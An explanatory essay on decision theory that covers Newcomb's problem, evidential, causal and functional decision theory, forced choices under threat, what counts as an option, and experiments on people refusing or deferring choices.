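# Forced choices, threats and penalised refusal in decision theory

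## Options, expected utility and the competing theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists and game theorists all work on it. Some of its hardest cases are those in which the agent would rather not choose but would be penalised for refusing. The victim of a threat is often in this position, and so is the person in the following case.

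A woman must take one of two closed boxes or pay a $10 fine. One box holds $100 and the other holds an invoice for $100. Yesterday, a man who knows her well put the invoice in whichever box he expected her to take.

Decision theorists disagree about whether evidence should count in cases like this, where her choice is evidence about what the boxes contain but does not cause it. If it counts, perhaps she should pay the $10 fine, because whichever box she takes will probably contain the bill, and losing $10 is better than losing $100. If it does not count, perhaps she should take a box. The money is already in one of them, and nothing she does now will move it. If she has no idea which box that is, either one is an even bet worth $0 on average, which is better than losing $10 for certain.

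### The parts of a decision

An option is something the agent can make true by deciding. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, add that the options in a problem exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The woman's options therefore include "take neither" as well as the two boxes, whatever she thinks of it. Many writers say "act" where others say "option", and the difference rarely matters.

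A state is a way things might be that the agent cannot control and that affects what she gets, such as the bill being in the left-hand box. An outcome is what she ends up with, described in as much detail as she cares about. In simple cases, the act and the state together determine the outcome.

Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference rather than of pleasure or money, so the agent's preferences need not be selfish or even sensible. Other things equal, a person who hates giving in to bullies has a lower utility for outcomes in which she gives in.

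Utilities are derived from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. One person's utilities therefore can't be compared directly with another's, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether a blackmailer's victim loses more than the blackmailer gains.

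To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and add up the results. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this out for a walker who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
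|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

So the walker should take the umbrella. If she minded the rain less, the answer could change even though she still ranked the outcomes in the same order. With utilities of 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 8 for a dry walk without it, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

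Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but Spencer and Wells describe a case where the act does affect the state. An extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10, and she has excellent reason to believe him. Suppose she takes "broken" and "unbroken" as her two states. Whichever state she comes back to, she is $10 better off for not having paid. Not paying therefore dominates paying, meaning that it is better in every state. Yet Spencer and Wells think it absurd to conclude that she must refuse, because whether she pays determines which state she comes back to. She loses $10 if she pays and $1,000, the price of a new windshield, if she doesn't.

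The probabilities in the sum must therefore depend on the act in some way. Barnett points out in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that the main theories all accept the rule of maximising expected utility but define expected utility differently, particularly in what the agent should hold fixed while she compares her acts. In the windshield case this difference hardly matters, since paying both causes the good state and is evidence for it. Theorists needed a case in which an act does one without the other.

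### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, presented a problem that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that she would one-box, or left the box empty if it guessed that she would two-box. The agent knows all this, including that the predictor is nearly always right.

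| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor is right 99% of the time. The calculations below use this figure as the probability that the predictor foresaw an act, given that the agent performs it, and count each dollar as one unit of utility.

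Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. She supposes that she has performed the act, treats that as a piece of news, and asks how good things would then probably be. With C for credence, U for utility, A for an act and O for an outcome:

EDT value of A = Σ C(O | A) × U(O)

The sum runs over all the outcomes, and C(O | A) is her credence in the outcome given the act. For Newcomb's problem this gives:

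- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT takes one box, and it isn't close. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for one-boxing under EDT. That is a slip, and they have the right figure elsewhere in the paper.)

The formula works only if the agent has a credence above zero that she will perform each of the acts she is considering. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, deny that a person who is still deciding should have any such credence. Spencer and Wells think she can. This matters because several of the harder problems in this area depend on an agent who notices which way she is leaning and learns from it.

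Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. In symbols, where A □→ O means "if A were performed, O would result":

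CDT value of A = Σ C(A □→ O) × U(O)

When the agent can list states that she has no influence over, there is a simpler way to get the same number. She takes her credence in each state S just as it stands, without conditioning on the act, and weights the outcomes by that:

CDT value of A = Σ C(S) × U(A & S)

In Newcomb's problem the states are "full" and "empty", because the predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty. Let x be the agent's credence that the box is full.

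- One box: x × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = x × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever x is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both, and usually gets $1,000 because the predictor will have foreseen her choice.

An agent who is almost sure that she will take both boxes therefore has a credence of about 0.01 that the opaque box is full. Taking both is worth about $11,000 to her under both EDT and CDT. The theories differ only in the value they assign to taking one box, the act she is not going to perform. Under EDT, it is worth $990,000, because the opaque box is probably full if she turns out to be a one-boxer. Under CDT, it is worth $10,000, because the box is probably empty and leaving $1,000 behind won't fill it.

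The two formulas give the same answer in the umbrella example because taking an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it. They also agree when an act is evidence for a state only because it causes that state, as in the windshield example. They can differ only when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

### Causal dominance

Many two-boxers argue that the opaque box is either full or empty, that the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes in either case, and that she should therefore take both. They prefer this argument to one based on either formula, which would beg the question against the other side.

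This argument for two-boxing has the same form as the bad argument for not paying the extortionist, so two-boxers have to say what makes it better. They reply that the agent has no influence over the states in this case. One option causally dominates another if it has the better outcome in every one of a set of states that the agent knows she cannot influence. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, but refusing the extortionist does not causally dominate paying him, because the moviegoer influences what happens to her windshield. In the case of the two boxes and the fine, no option causally dominates any other. Each box is better than the fine if it holds the money and worse if it holds the bill.

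A causally dominated option can never have the highest CDT value, so anyone who accepts CDT must also accept that choosing such an option is irrational. However, someone can think such choices are irrational without accepting CDT. Spencer and Wells favour two-boxing, but they argue that an agent may sometimes rationally choose a causally dominated option, so they look for another argument for taking both boxes.

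The usual reply is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it shows one-boxing to be rational. In their view, the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people. They can agree that a person who expects to meet the predictor should train herself beforehand to be a one-boxer, because the training would cause the predictor to fill the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out this position, on which it is rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Much of the argument over threats is about whether this position is tenable, since a disposition to refuse may protect a person even though each actual refusal hurts her.

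Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

EDT also faces an embarrassing case. Suppose that smoking is harmless and is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion in the arteries causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. A woman who would enjoy smoking, and who follows the plain EDT formula, abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Abstaining does not affect whether she has it, so she seems to be giving up a pleasure to avoid bad news. Some defenders of EDT have refined the theory so that she smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same refinements lead her to take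 both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Evaluating the procedure instead of the act

Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who takes one box and also smokes. On their functional decision theory (FDT), she should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The predictor guessed by modelling how she reasons, so when she considers each choice, she supposes that the model reached it too. Her expected payoff is then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, as under EDT. A lesion does not model anybody's reasoning, so she holds it fixed and smokes, as under CDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defends the theory, which is still new and disputed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published his referee's report on the Yudkowsky and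 Soares paper, partly to explain why he thinks the account is wrong.

### What counts as a predictor

The predictor in Nozick's problem doesn't need unusual powers, though readers sometimes dismiss the problem because the predictor could be a being from another planet. Barnett quotes a version by Howard Sobel in which the predictor is a rich psychologist who uses only facts about the past, such as a person's childhood or her answers to Rorschach tests. He has made the offer to two hundred people and been wrong about one.

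Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, weakened the requirements further. He argued that the problem needs only a "potentially predictive process" that the agent's choice cannot affect and whose result determines whether she gets the million. Nobody has to form a belief about what she will do, and a computer could run the process and release the money automatically. The process usually comes before the choice, but Lewis allowed it to happen at the same time or afterwards. In practice, a predictor is anything whose output correlates with the choice without being an effect of it.

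One such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. Lewis observed that the most readily available replica is another person. Suppose two prisoners are each offered $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other turns down the offer. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither acted selfishly. Each prisoner also faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner as the predictor. Lewis would take the $1,000 no matter how alike the two prisoners were.

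Another person is a poor replica but may be good enough, because with these sums of money EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the predictor is very slightly more accurate than a coin toss. A blackmailer who picks his victims by guessing who will pay is also a predictor, even if he is wrong fairly often.

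## What makes a choice forced

People call a choice forced for several different reasons:

- The options are logically exhaustive, so the agent is bound to take one of them.
- Doing nothing is possible, but it has an outcome of its own.
- Another agent has attached a penalty to refusing.
- The agent believes that there is no way out, and may be wrong.

Every properly described decision is forced in the sense that its options are exhaustive, meaning they cover every possibility. The woman with the two boxes and the $10 fine has to take the left box, the right box or neither. But a customer in a shop also has to buy one thing, buy another or buy nothing, so exhaustiveness doesn't distinguish a hostage from a customer. The two best-known philosophical claims that a choice is forced both appeal to exhaustiveness, although both depend on what happens to a person who does nothing.

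### James's forced option

William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), defended the right to hold a religious belief without sufficient evidence. He calls a decision between two hypotheses an "option", and an option is forced when there is "no standing place outside of the alternative", as in "Either accept this truth or go without it". Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is avoidable, because a person can stay at home. "Either love me or hate me" is also avoidable, because the person addressed can be indifferent.

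Whether a choice is forced depends largely on how it is worded. "Take an umbrella out or don't" is exhaustive, because staying at home is one way of not taking it out. In the same way, "go without it" covers both rejecting a claim and suspending judgement about it. James groups these two attitudes together because he thinks that religious belief, if true, brings a good even in this life, and that a sceptic who waits for more evidence loses this good as surely as an unbeliever does. He compares the sceptic to a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he isn't sure she will prove an angel, and who loses her as decisively as if he had married someone else.

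With suspended judgement given its own row, James's decision looks like this:

| | Religion is true | Religion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | has the good, holds a truth | holds an error |
| Disbelieve | loses the good, holds an error | holds a truth |
| Suspend judgement | loses the good, holds no error | holds no error |

The unbeliever and the sceptic do equally badly as far as the good is concerned, but the sceptic runs no risk of error. James concedes this, and says only that the option is forced "so far as that good goes". So suspending judgement is a third course, and how bad it is depends on how much a person minds being wrong. The mathematician William Clifford, James's main opponent, minded a great deal and thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, while James minded less. James seems right that scepticism is itself a risky choice, but that risk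 does not make suspending judgement impossible.

How much a person loses by not choosing also depends on how long the offer lasts. A suitor who waits a week may lose nothing. James recommends waiting on most scientific questions, because most people are no worse off without a theory of X-rays.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argues in the *Pensées*, his seventeenth-century notes in defence of Christianity, that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and that someone who bets on God stakes something finite for a chance of infinite happiness. He imagines an objector who says the right course is not to wager at all, and replies, "Yes; but you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked."

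Pascal gives no further argument at this point. The natural defence is that someone who declines to bet will live and die without faith and get whatever unbelievers get, so abstaining is a third option with the same payoffs as betting against God. But this rests on the theological assumption that God treats agnostics and atheists alike. If God punished denial but overlooked doubt, abstaining would have different payoffs from betting against God.

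Another difficulty with Pascal's calculation is that a person who abstains today may still come to believe later. If the prize is infinite, even a one-in-a-million chance of winning it has infinite expected utility, so the calculation does not rank betting now above waiting.

The objector later complains, "I am forced to wager, and am not free", because he is so made that he cannot believe. This is a good complaint, since an option is something the agent can make true by deciding, and people can't usually believe things at will. Schwarz (2020) says in *Objects of Choice*, for example, that he cannot make himself believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Pascal accepts the point and instead asks the objector to behave as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said, which Pascal says will lead to belief. The objector can decide whether to do that, and Pascal's "must" amounts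 to the claim that if he doesn't, he has in effect bet against God.

### A captor's demand

A captor can put a price on doing nothing deliberately. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* (1979), a doctor at Auschwitz tells a mother that she may keep one of her two children, and that he will send both to their deaths if she doesn't choose. It is tempting to say that she has two options, but she has at least three. The utilities here simply count the surviving children:

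| | Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Name A as the child to keep | A lives, B dies | 1 |
| Name B as the child to keep | B lives, A dies | 1 |
| Say nothing | both die | 0 |

Sophie can refuse to choose, though refusing is a bad option. She does refuse at first, screaming that she can't choose, and gives up her daughter only after the doctor orders both children away.

Leaving silence out of the table would do no harm as long as these numbers were right, because it has the lowest utility. However, they may not be. Suppose the mother would find it terrible to have picked out the child who dies, and that this costs her an amount c. Naming a child is then worth 1 − c, and silence is better if c is more than 1. Or suppose she thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the doctor is bluffing and will spare both children if she is silent. Silence is then worth 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. That is still less than 1,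 but a slightly less convincing doctor could change the answer. (Whether a proposal like the doctor's is a threat or an offer depends on what one compares it with, but silence has a row in the table either way.)

Exactly what the captor penalises also matters. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes someone who would like to skip church but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip it, though not those who forget or sleep through their alarms. Suppose a morning at home is worth 10 to her, church 0 and the punishment −100. She thinks that if she stays at home, there is only a 5% chance that it will be because she decided to.

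- Staying at home: 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5
- Deciding to stay at home: 10 − 100 = −90

The first figure is higher than the value of going to church, but she can't use it to guide her choice because she can't decide to oversleep by accident. Hedden concludes that she should evaluate the decision instead. Similarly, if a captor punishes defiance but spares anyone who faints, the fact that silence is often harmless gives a prisoner no reason to decide to be silent.

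### What fixes an agent's options

Hedden asks more broadly what counts as an option in a decision table. He considers whether an agent's options are what she can actually do, what she believes she can do, what she knows she can do, or the decisions she can make.

His main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. If her options are whatever she can in fact do, she ought to ford the creek. Hedden thinks this is wrong. To ford a creek is to get across it, so when Jane works out the expected utility of fording, she supposes that she gets across. Under that supposition, her probability of being swept away is zero, and the danger drops out of the sum. Suppose getting across is worth 10, turning back 0 and being swept away −100, and that she gives herself a 70% chance of success:

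- Fording the creek: 10
- Deciding to ford the creek: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23

If a hiker's options are whatever she believes she can do, then a hiker who overrates her abilities ought to do something impossible. Suppose instead that her options are only what she knows she can do. Then two hikers with the same beliefs and desires could have different options because one faces an easier creek, and neither would be in a position to know what she ought to do. Hedden therefore says that an agent's options are all and only the decisions she is able to make at the time. Mullen (2018) defends a similar view, on which an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make.

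Spencer and Wells also identify options with decisions, but they add a "null decision". The options need something like this to cover every possibility, because a person may reach a deadline without deciding anything. On Hedden's definition, a mother who dithers until the doctor loses patience has taken none of her options. It seems better to give her two rows, one for deciding to say nothing and one for failing to decide. The two have the same outcome if the doctor cares only whether he hears a name, but their outcomes may differ if he wants to punish defiance.

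Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, objects that the world can interfere with decisions as well as actions. His examples are based on Harry Frankfurt's idea of a demon that watches a person's brain and steps in if she is about to make a decision it doesn't want. Hedden had replied that a person watched by such a demon is not subject to the demands of rationality at all. Against this, Koon imagines a man who can invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will intervene only if he is about to choose the woodchipper. The man buys the lottery tickets, and Koon thinks he can still be criticised for not investing.

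Hedden later narrowed his claim to demons that block the option that seems best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who blocks investing. If the man jumps into the woodchipper when he could have bought lottery tickets, he is surely still acting irrationally.

Koon also has a more general argument. For any agent at any moment, there could be another person in the same mental state who is about to be hit by a bus. That person has no time to act on any decision and so has no options. If people in the same mental state must have the same options, nobody ever has any. The argument is hard to reject for anyone who accepts that an option must be something the agent can do. An agent's options therefore depend partly on facts outside her mind, and she can be wrong about what her options are.

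Koon proposes that options are complete combinations of the smallest movements a person can consciously control. There would be a vast number of these combinations. Schwarz prefers to treat options as bare labels for the inner states that control behaviour. An agent learns from experience what each state is likely to bring about, much as a robot might learn the effects of its motor commands. Schwarz doesn't think anyone needs to draw up decision tables this way, because ordinary descriptions of acts usually give the same answer.

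### Options left out by mistake

Schwarz describes an agent who believes that her options are A and B when they are really A and C. For her, B and C are both better than A. It seems wrong to say that she rationally ought to do C, which she doesn't know about, or B, which she can't do.

Suppose the mother in the captor's case believes that every door is locked, but one is open, and she could save both children by leaving through it. Leaving would be worth 2, but the best option in her table is worth 1, so she names a child. She calculates correctly from her table but loses a child she could have saved. Koon points out that if what she ought to do depends on her real options, the "ought" gives her no guidance, and it seems unfair to blame her for missing an exit she didn't know about. If it depends on what she believes, she has done what she ought to do.

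If the mistake was unreasonable, Hedden would criticise her belief but not her decision. Koon would distinguish what she ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence, so he can criticise someone who could easily have tried the handle but didn't.

Being unsure whether there is a way out does less harm than being wrongly certain that there is none. If the mother gives some credence q to a door being open, she can add "try the door" to her table. If nobody will notice a failed attempt and she can still name a child afterwards, trying is worth q × 2 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + q, which is better than naming a child straight away for any q above 0. If the captor will kill both children when she fails, trying is worth 2q, and she should do it only if q is more than 1/2. If she is certain that there is no way out, she will see no point in looking for one, so a captor who wants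 to be obeyed has good reason to encourage that belief.

A decision table can include an option but omit its danger. Schwarz describes someone who suspects that a demon will strike her down if it detects that she is about to decide to turn left. This seems a good reason not to decide to turn left, but it drops out of the calculation, as the danger did for Jane. If the demon acts in time, she never makes the decision, so the probability that it struck, given that she made the decision, is zero. A guard who shoots prisoners at the first sign of refusal, before they have decided anything, would raise the same problem. Schwarz has no ready solution and suggests that decision theory may have to set such cases aside.

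### Being sure that one will not refuse

The mother may be certain that she won't stay silent and still be able to. As a rough test, Schwarz says that a person can do something if some change in her beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brought it about. The mother can stay silent by this test, because she would do so if she wanted different things. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter can't avoid the ground, because she will hit it whatever she wants. In Koon's example, the man is certain not to jump into the woodchipper whether or not the angel is there, but only the angel makes him unable to choose to jump. It is not always this clear what a person is able to choose. Hedden mentions a view on which a person may be so deeply averse to murder that she is unable to decide to commit one.

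People do sometimes have to take predictions about themselves into account. Hedden discusses a professor who has been invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and he is able to do so, but he believes that if he accepts he will put it off forever, which would be worse than declining. Hedden thinks he should decline. The professor may still be open to criticism, but for being weak-willed, now or in the past, or for believing without good evidence that he would procrastinate. He is predicting what he will do later, which his decision today may not control, whereas the mother is predicting the very decision she is making. As *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) puts it, reasoning of the form "I am unlikely to do this, so I shouldn't" is always fallacious.

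Neither EDT nor CDT normally allows this fallacy. As Kment notes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, both weight each outcome by its probability under the supposition that the agent performs the act. For EDT this is her conditional credence, which the standard definition makes a ratio:

C(O | A) = C(O & A) / C(A)

Let A be the mother's silence and O the death of both children. If her credence in A is 0.5 and her credence in O & A is 0.495, the ratio is 0.99. If she is much surer that she will speak, and the two figures are 0.001 and 0.00099, it is still 0.99. How likely she is to stay silent makes no difference in itself. (Under CDT, it may matter indirectly. In the case of the two boxes, the woman's leaning towards one of them affects what she thinks is inside.)

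But if she is certain that she will speak, both credences are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. EDT then can't assign silence a value, so she can't compare it with naming a child.

CDT uses her credence that both children would die if she said nothing. She can be 99% confident of that even if she is certain she will speak. If the utility is 2 when both survive and 0 when both die, silence has a CDT value of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, which is well below 1. This seems closer to how people think. Someone certain she won't jump off a bridge is usually certain because she knows what would happen if she did.

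A defender of EDT can treat conditional credence as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so that it may exist even when the condition has probability zero. Or the defender can deny that the mother should ever be certain of what she will do. Many philosophers who model belief as probability reject certainty about anything that could have been otherwise. But if the mother's credence in silence is tiny, most of it may be credence in odd possibilities, such as her fainting before she can speak. If the doctor would spare her children in that case, EDT could rate silence highly for a reason that is no use to her. She can avoid this by evaluating the decision to stay silent rather than silence itself, as in the example about church, provided that her credence in making that decision is above zero.

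### Whether deliberators can predict their own choices

All this assumes that a person who is still deciding can have a credence about what she will decide, which Spohn and Levi deny. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines two of their arguments. The first assumes that a person's credence is linked to the odds at which she would bet. Suppose someone offers a woman a bet in which she wins $10 if she raises her hand in the next minute and loses $1 if she doesn't. She will probably take the bet and raise her hand because she wants the $10, so her accepting it doesn't show how likely she had thought she was to raise her hand. The second argument is that credences about one's own choice would be useless, because they play no part in choosing.

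Rabinowicz found neither argument compelling. Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that he still held the thesis. Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments for it and suggests several uses for credences about one's own options. Liu and Price defend the thesis on different grounds, appealing to the "transparency" of a person's view of her own mind. Roughly, when asked what she intends to do, she answers by thinking about what to do rather than by looking for evidence about herself.

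The usefulness argument is weak at least when somebody has already predicted what the agent will do. She can then infer something about the prediction from her credence about her own choice, even though that credence gives her no direct reason to choose either way. The betting argument is harder to dismiss, but it may show only that bets are a poor way to measure this kind of credence. If Spohn and Levi are right, EDT's difficulty extends well beyond the case of certainty, because the mother has no credence in any of her options while she is still deciding. The ratio is then undefined for naming a child as well as for saying nothing.

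## Not choosing as an option: incomplete preferences and experiments

A refusal option is the option of taking none of the alternatives on offer, whatever then happens. A prisoner who won't answer her captor takes it, and so does a shopper who goes home without buying anything. Gerasimou (2020) points out in *The Decision-Conflict Logit* that economists' standard models treat refusing like any other option. It has a utility, and people refuse when that utility is higher than that of everything else on the menu. On this view, a shopper who leaves without a camera has shown that she would rather keep her money than buy any camera in the shop.

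This view depends on the completeness axiom, one of the assumptions from which decision theorists derive utilities. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she finds one at least as good as the other. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. Suppose her preferences are also transitive, so that if she finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, she finds x at least as good as z. Then every finite menu contains something that she finds at least as good as everything else on it. If the menu includes refusing, she can always identify a best option, so she never refuses merely because she can't decide.

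It follows that adding an option should not turn a choice into a refusal unless the chooser learns something from the new option. If a shopper prefers a camera to leaving with nothing, she still prefers it when the shop puts a second camera beside it, so leaving with nothing can't be best. That could change if she learns from the second camera that, for example, better ones are probably on sale down the road.

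The traveller who ranked Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam also needed complete preferences. If she had been unable to compare Bangkok with any lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that gave Cardiff a chance of 0.6 to 0.8, Bangkok would have had no single utility.

### Refusing because nothing is best

A person has incomplete preferences if there are two options that she can't rank and isn't indifferent between. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopaedias and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. If he had been indifferent, a small discount on one would have led him to buy it, but someone who can't rank them may still be unable to choose after the discount.

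Gerasimou (2015), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, proposes a rule for such people. They take an item if they find it at least as good as everything else on the menu, and if there is no such item they defer. In symbols, where A is the menu, C(A) is the set of items the person is willing to take, and ≽ means "at least as good as":

C(A) = {x in A : x ≽ y for every y in A}

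Suppose a customer prefers both the new edition of an encyclopaedia and a rival encyclopaedia to the old edition, but can't rank the new edition against the rival. If C(A) is empty, she takes nothing.

| On the shelf | At least as good as everything else there | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| New edition, old edition | New edition | Buys the new edition |
| Rival, old edition | Rival | Buys the rival |
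| New edition, old edition, rival | Nothing | Buys nothing |

She would buy an encyclopaedia from the first shelf, but she would buy nothing if the shop added the rival to that shelf. If the shop then added a fourth encyclopaedia that she liked better than the other three, she would buy that.

Gerasimou proves that a person's choices fit this rule, for some transitive ranking that may be incomplete, exactly when they meet four conditions:

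- She takes any item that is the only one on offer.
- If she ever takes x and leaves y, she never takes y when x is available.
- If she takes x from a menu, she also takes it from any smaller menu that includes it.
- If she takes x when y is available, and takes y from a second menu, she takes x when the two menus are combined.

So a person who often can't decide need not contradict herself. The conditions also concern only behaviour, which means that experimenters can test them.

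People may also refuse for other reasons. Gerasimou describes a person with complete preferences who refuses when even the best item falls short of a fixed standard. Adding items can never make this person refuse. He also describes a person who refuses when a menu is too complicated. In his later probabilistic model, the chance of refusing is D / (U + D), where U is the total utility of the items and D is the difficulty of choosing among them. Suppose two items have a utility of 4 each and D is 2. The chance of refusing is then 2/10, or 20%. If a third item of utility 4 raises D to 6, the chance rises to 6/18, or 33%. If the third item instead has a utility of 20 and raises D only to 4, the chance falls to 4/32, or 12.5%.

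### When refusing is worse than every alternative

The 2015 rule does not include refusal among the options it ranks. The customer would buy either encyclopaedia if it were the only one in the shop, so presumably she prefers each of them to nothing. If "buy nothing" gets its own row in her decision table, it ranks below both the new edition and the rival. She therefore has a good reason to buy one of them, even though she has no reason to choose either over the other.

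This matters much more when refusing carries a heavy penalty. The mother in the captor's case may be unable to rank her children. If she follows the rule, she says nothing and both die. It seems better to take any option that no other option beats. She could then name either child but could not stay silent, unless she thinks naming one is worse than losing both. In economists' models of this kind, nobody defers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not test these models properly because each subject could choose at most one item from a menu.

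Declining to swap whenever one has no preference protects against a certain kind of exploitation. Someone who swaps freely between things she can't rank might trade the new edition for the rival, and then the rival for a scuffed copy of the new edition, which is worse than what she started with. Someone who swaps only for things she prefers can't be led into this. The protection is worth having if refusing carries no penalty, but it would be a poor reason to let a captor kill both children.

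The rule is more plausible if refusing means postponing. In Gerasimou's two-period version, a person who defers in the first period has ranked all the options by the second, perhaps after learning more, and then chooses. Waiting is sensible if the options will still be available later and the delay does little harm. Most of the experiments studied such delays.

### Shoppers who buy nothing

Dhar's *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997) reported a series of studies of students. In the first, 190 of them imagined shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. They could buy, ask for more information or look for other products. About 59% chose to buy when they saw a single attractive product, but only about 48% chose to buy either product when they also saw a second that was about equally attractive. We would expect this drop if some students couldn't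 rank the two products. It is hard to reconcile with complete preferences unless students learned something about the market from the second product.

Dhar tried to rule out that explanation by showing 300 other students the same five products before giving each student a menu of one or two. Adding a second attractive product still raised the share who bought nothing by 12 percentage points.

However, adding a clearly inferior product made people more likely to buy. In the first study, purchases rose from about 59% to 73%, and in the second the share who bought nothing roughly halved. Neither completeness nor Gerasimou's rule gives a reason to expect this, because adding a bad product changes nothing for a person who would buy the good one anyway. Dhar thinks people often work out their preferences by comparing the items in front of them, and commit when one is well ahead. In another of his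 studies, 190 students chose between two attractive products, and half of them first rated how much each feature affected their choice. The rating raised the share who refused by 17 percentage points, which is odd if the students had fixed preferences, whether complete or incomplete.

People don't always like to abstain, either. *'Tis better to choose and lose than to never choose at all* (Ashby, Rakow and Yechiam, 2017) reports two online experiments, with 207 and 231 participants, who made 100 decisions about each of several sets of gambles. One set included a gamble that won 28 points a third of the time and otherwise lost 53. Participants could always press a button that gave zero points, labelled "0 pts. with certainty" for half of them and "observe" for the others. Both groups saw how every gamble turned out, so the two buttons did the same thing.

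When gambles lost money on average, people played 45% of the time if the alternative was a certain zero and 56% of the time if it was to observe. In the second experiment, where the buttons also displayed the odds, they played 51% and 60% of the time. A defender of utility theory can consistently say that these people valued taking part, but would then have to explain why Dhar's students so readily stayed out. The stakes were also tiny, with 30 points worth one cent. In the second experiment, the difference on losing gambles was no longer statistically significant over the last 25 decisions.

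### Putting a price on delay

If people defer only because waiting has no downside, a penalty should stop them. In *Weighing waiting*, Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007) asked 160 students to imagine registering for an interesting course. Some read that a less popular professor would teach it, and others that they would find out tomorrow whether he would. The news shouldn't have mattered much, because 89% of a separate group said they would enrol even with the less popular professor. The researchers varied the risk of waiting by saying that the course had either six seats left or one. The table gives the share who put off deciding, with 40 students in each cell.

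| | Six seats left | One seat left |
|---|---|---|
| Professor not yet known | 48% | 0% |
| Less popular professor certain | 32% | 21% |

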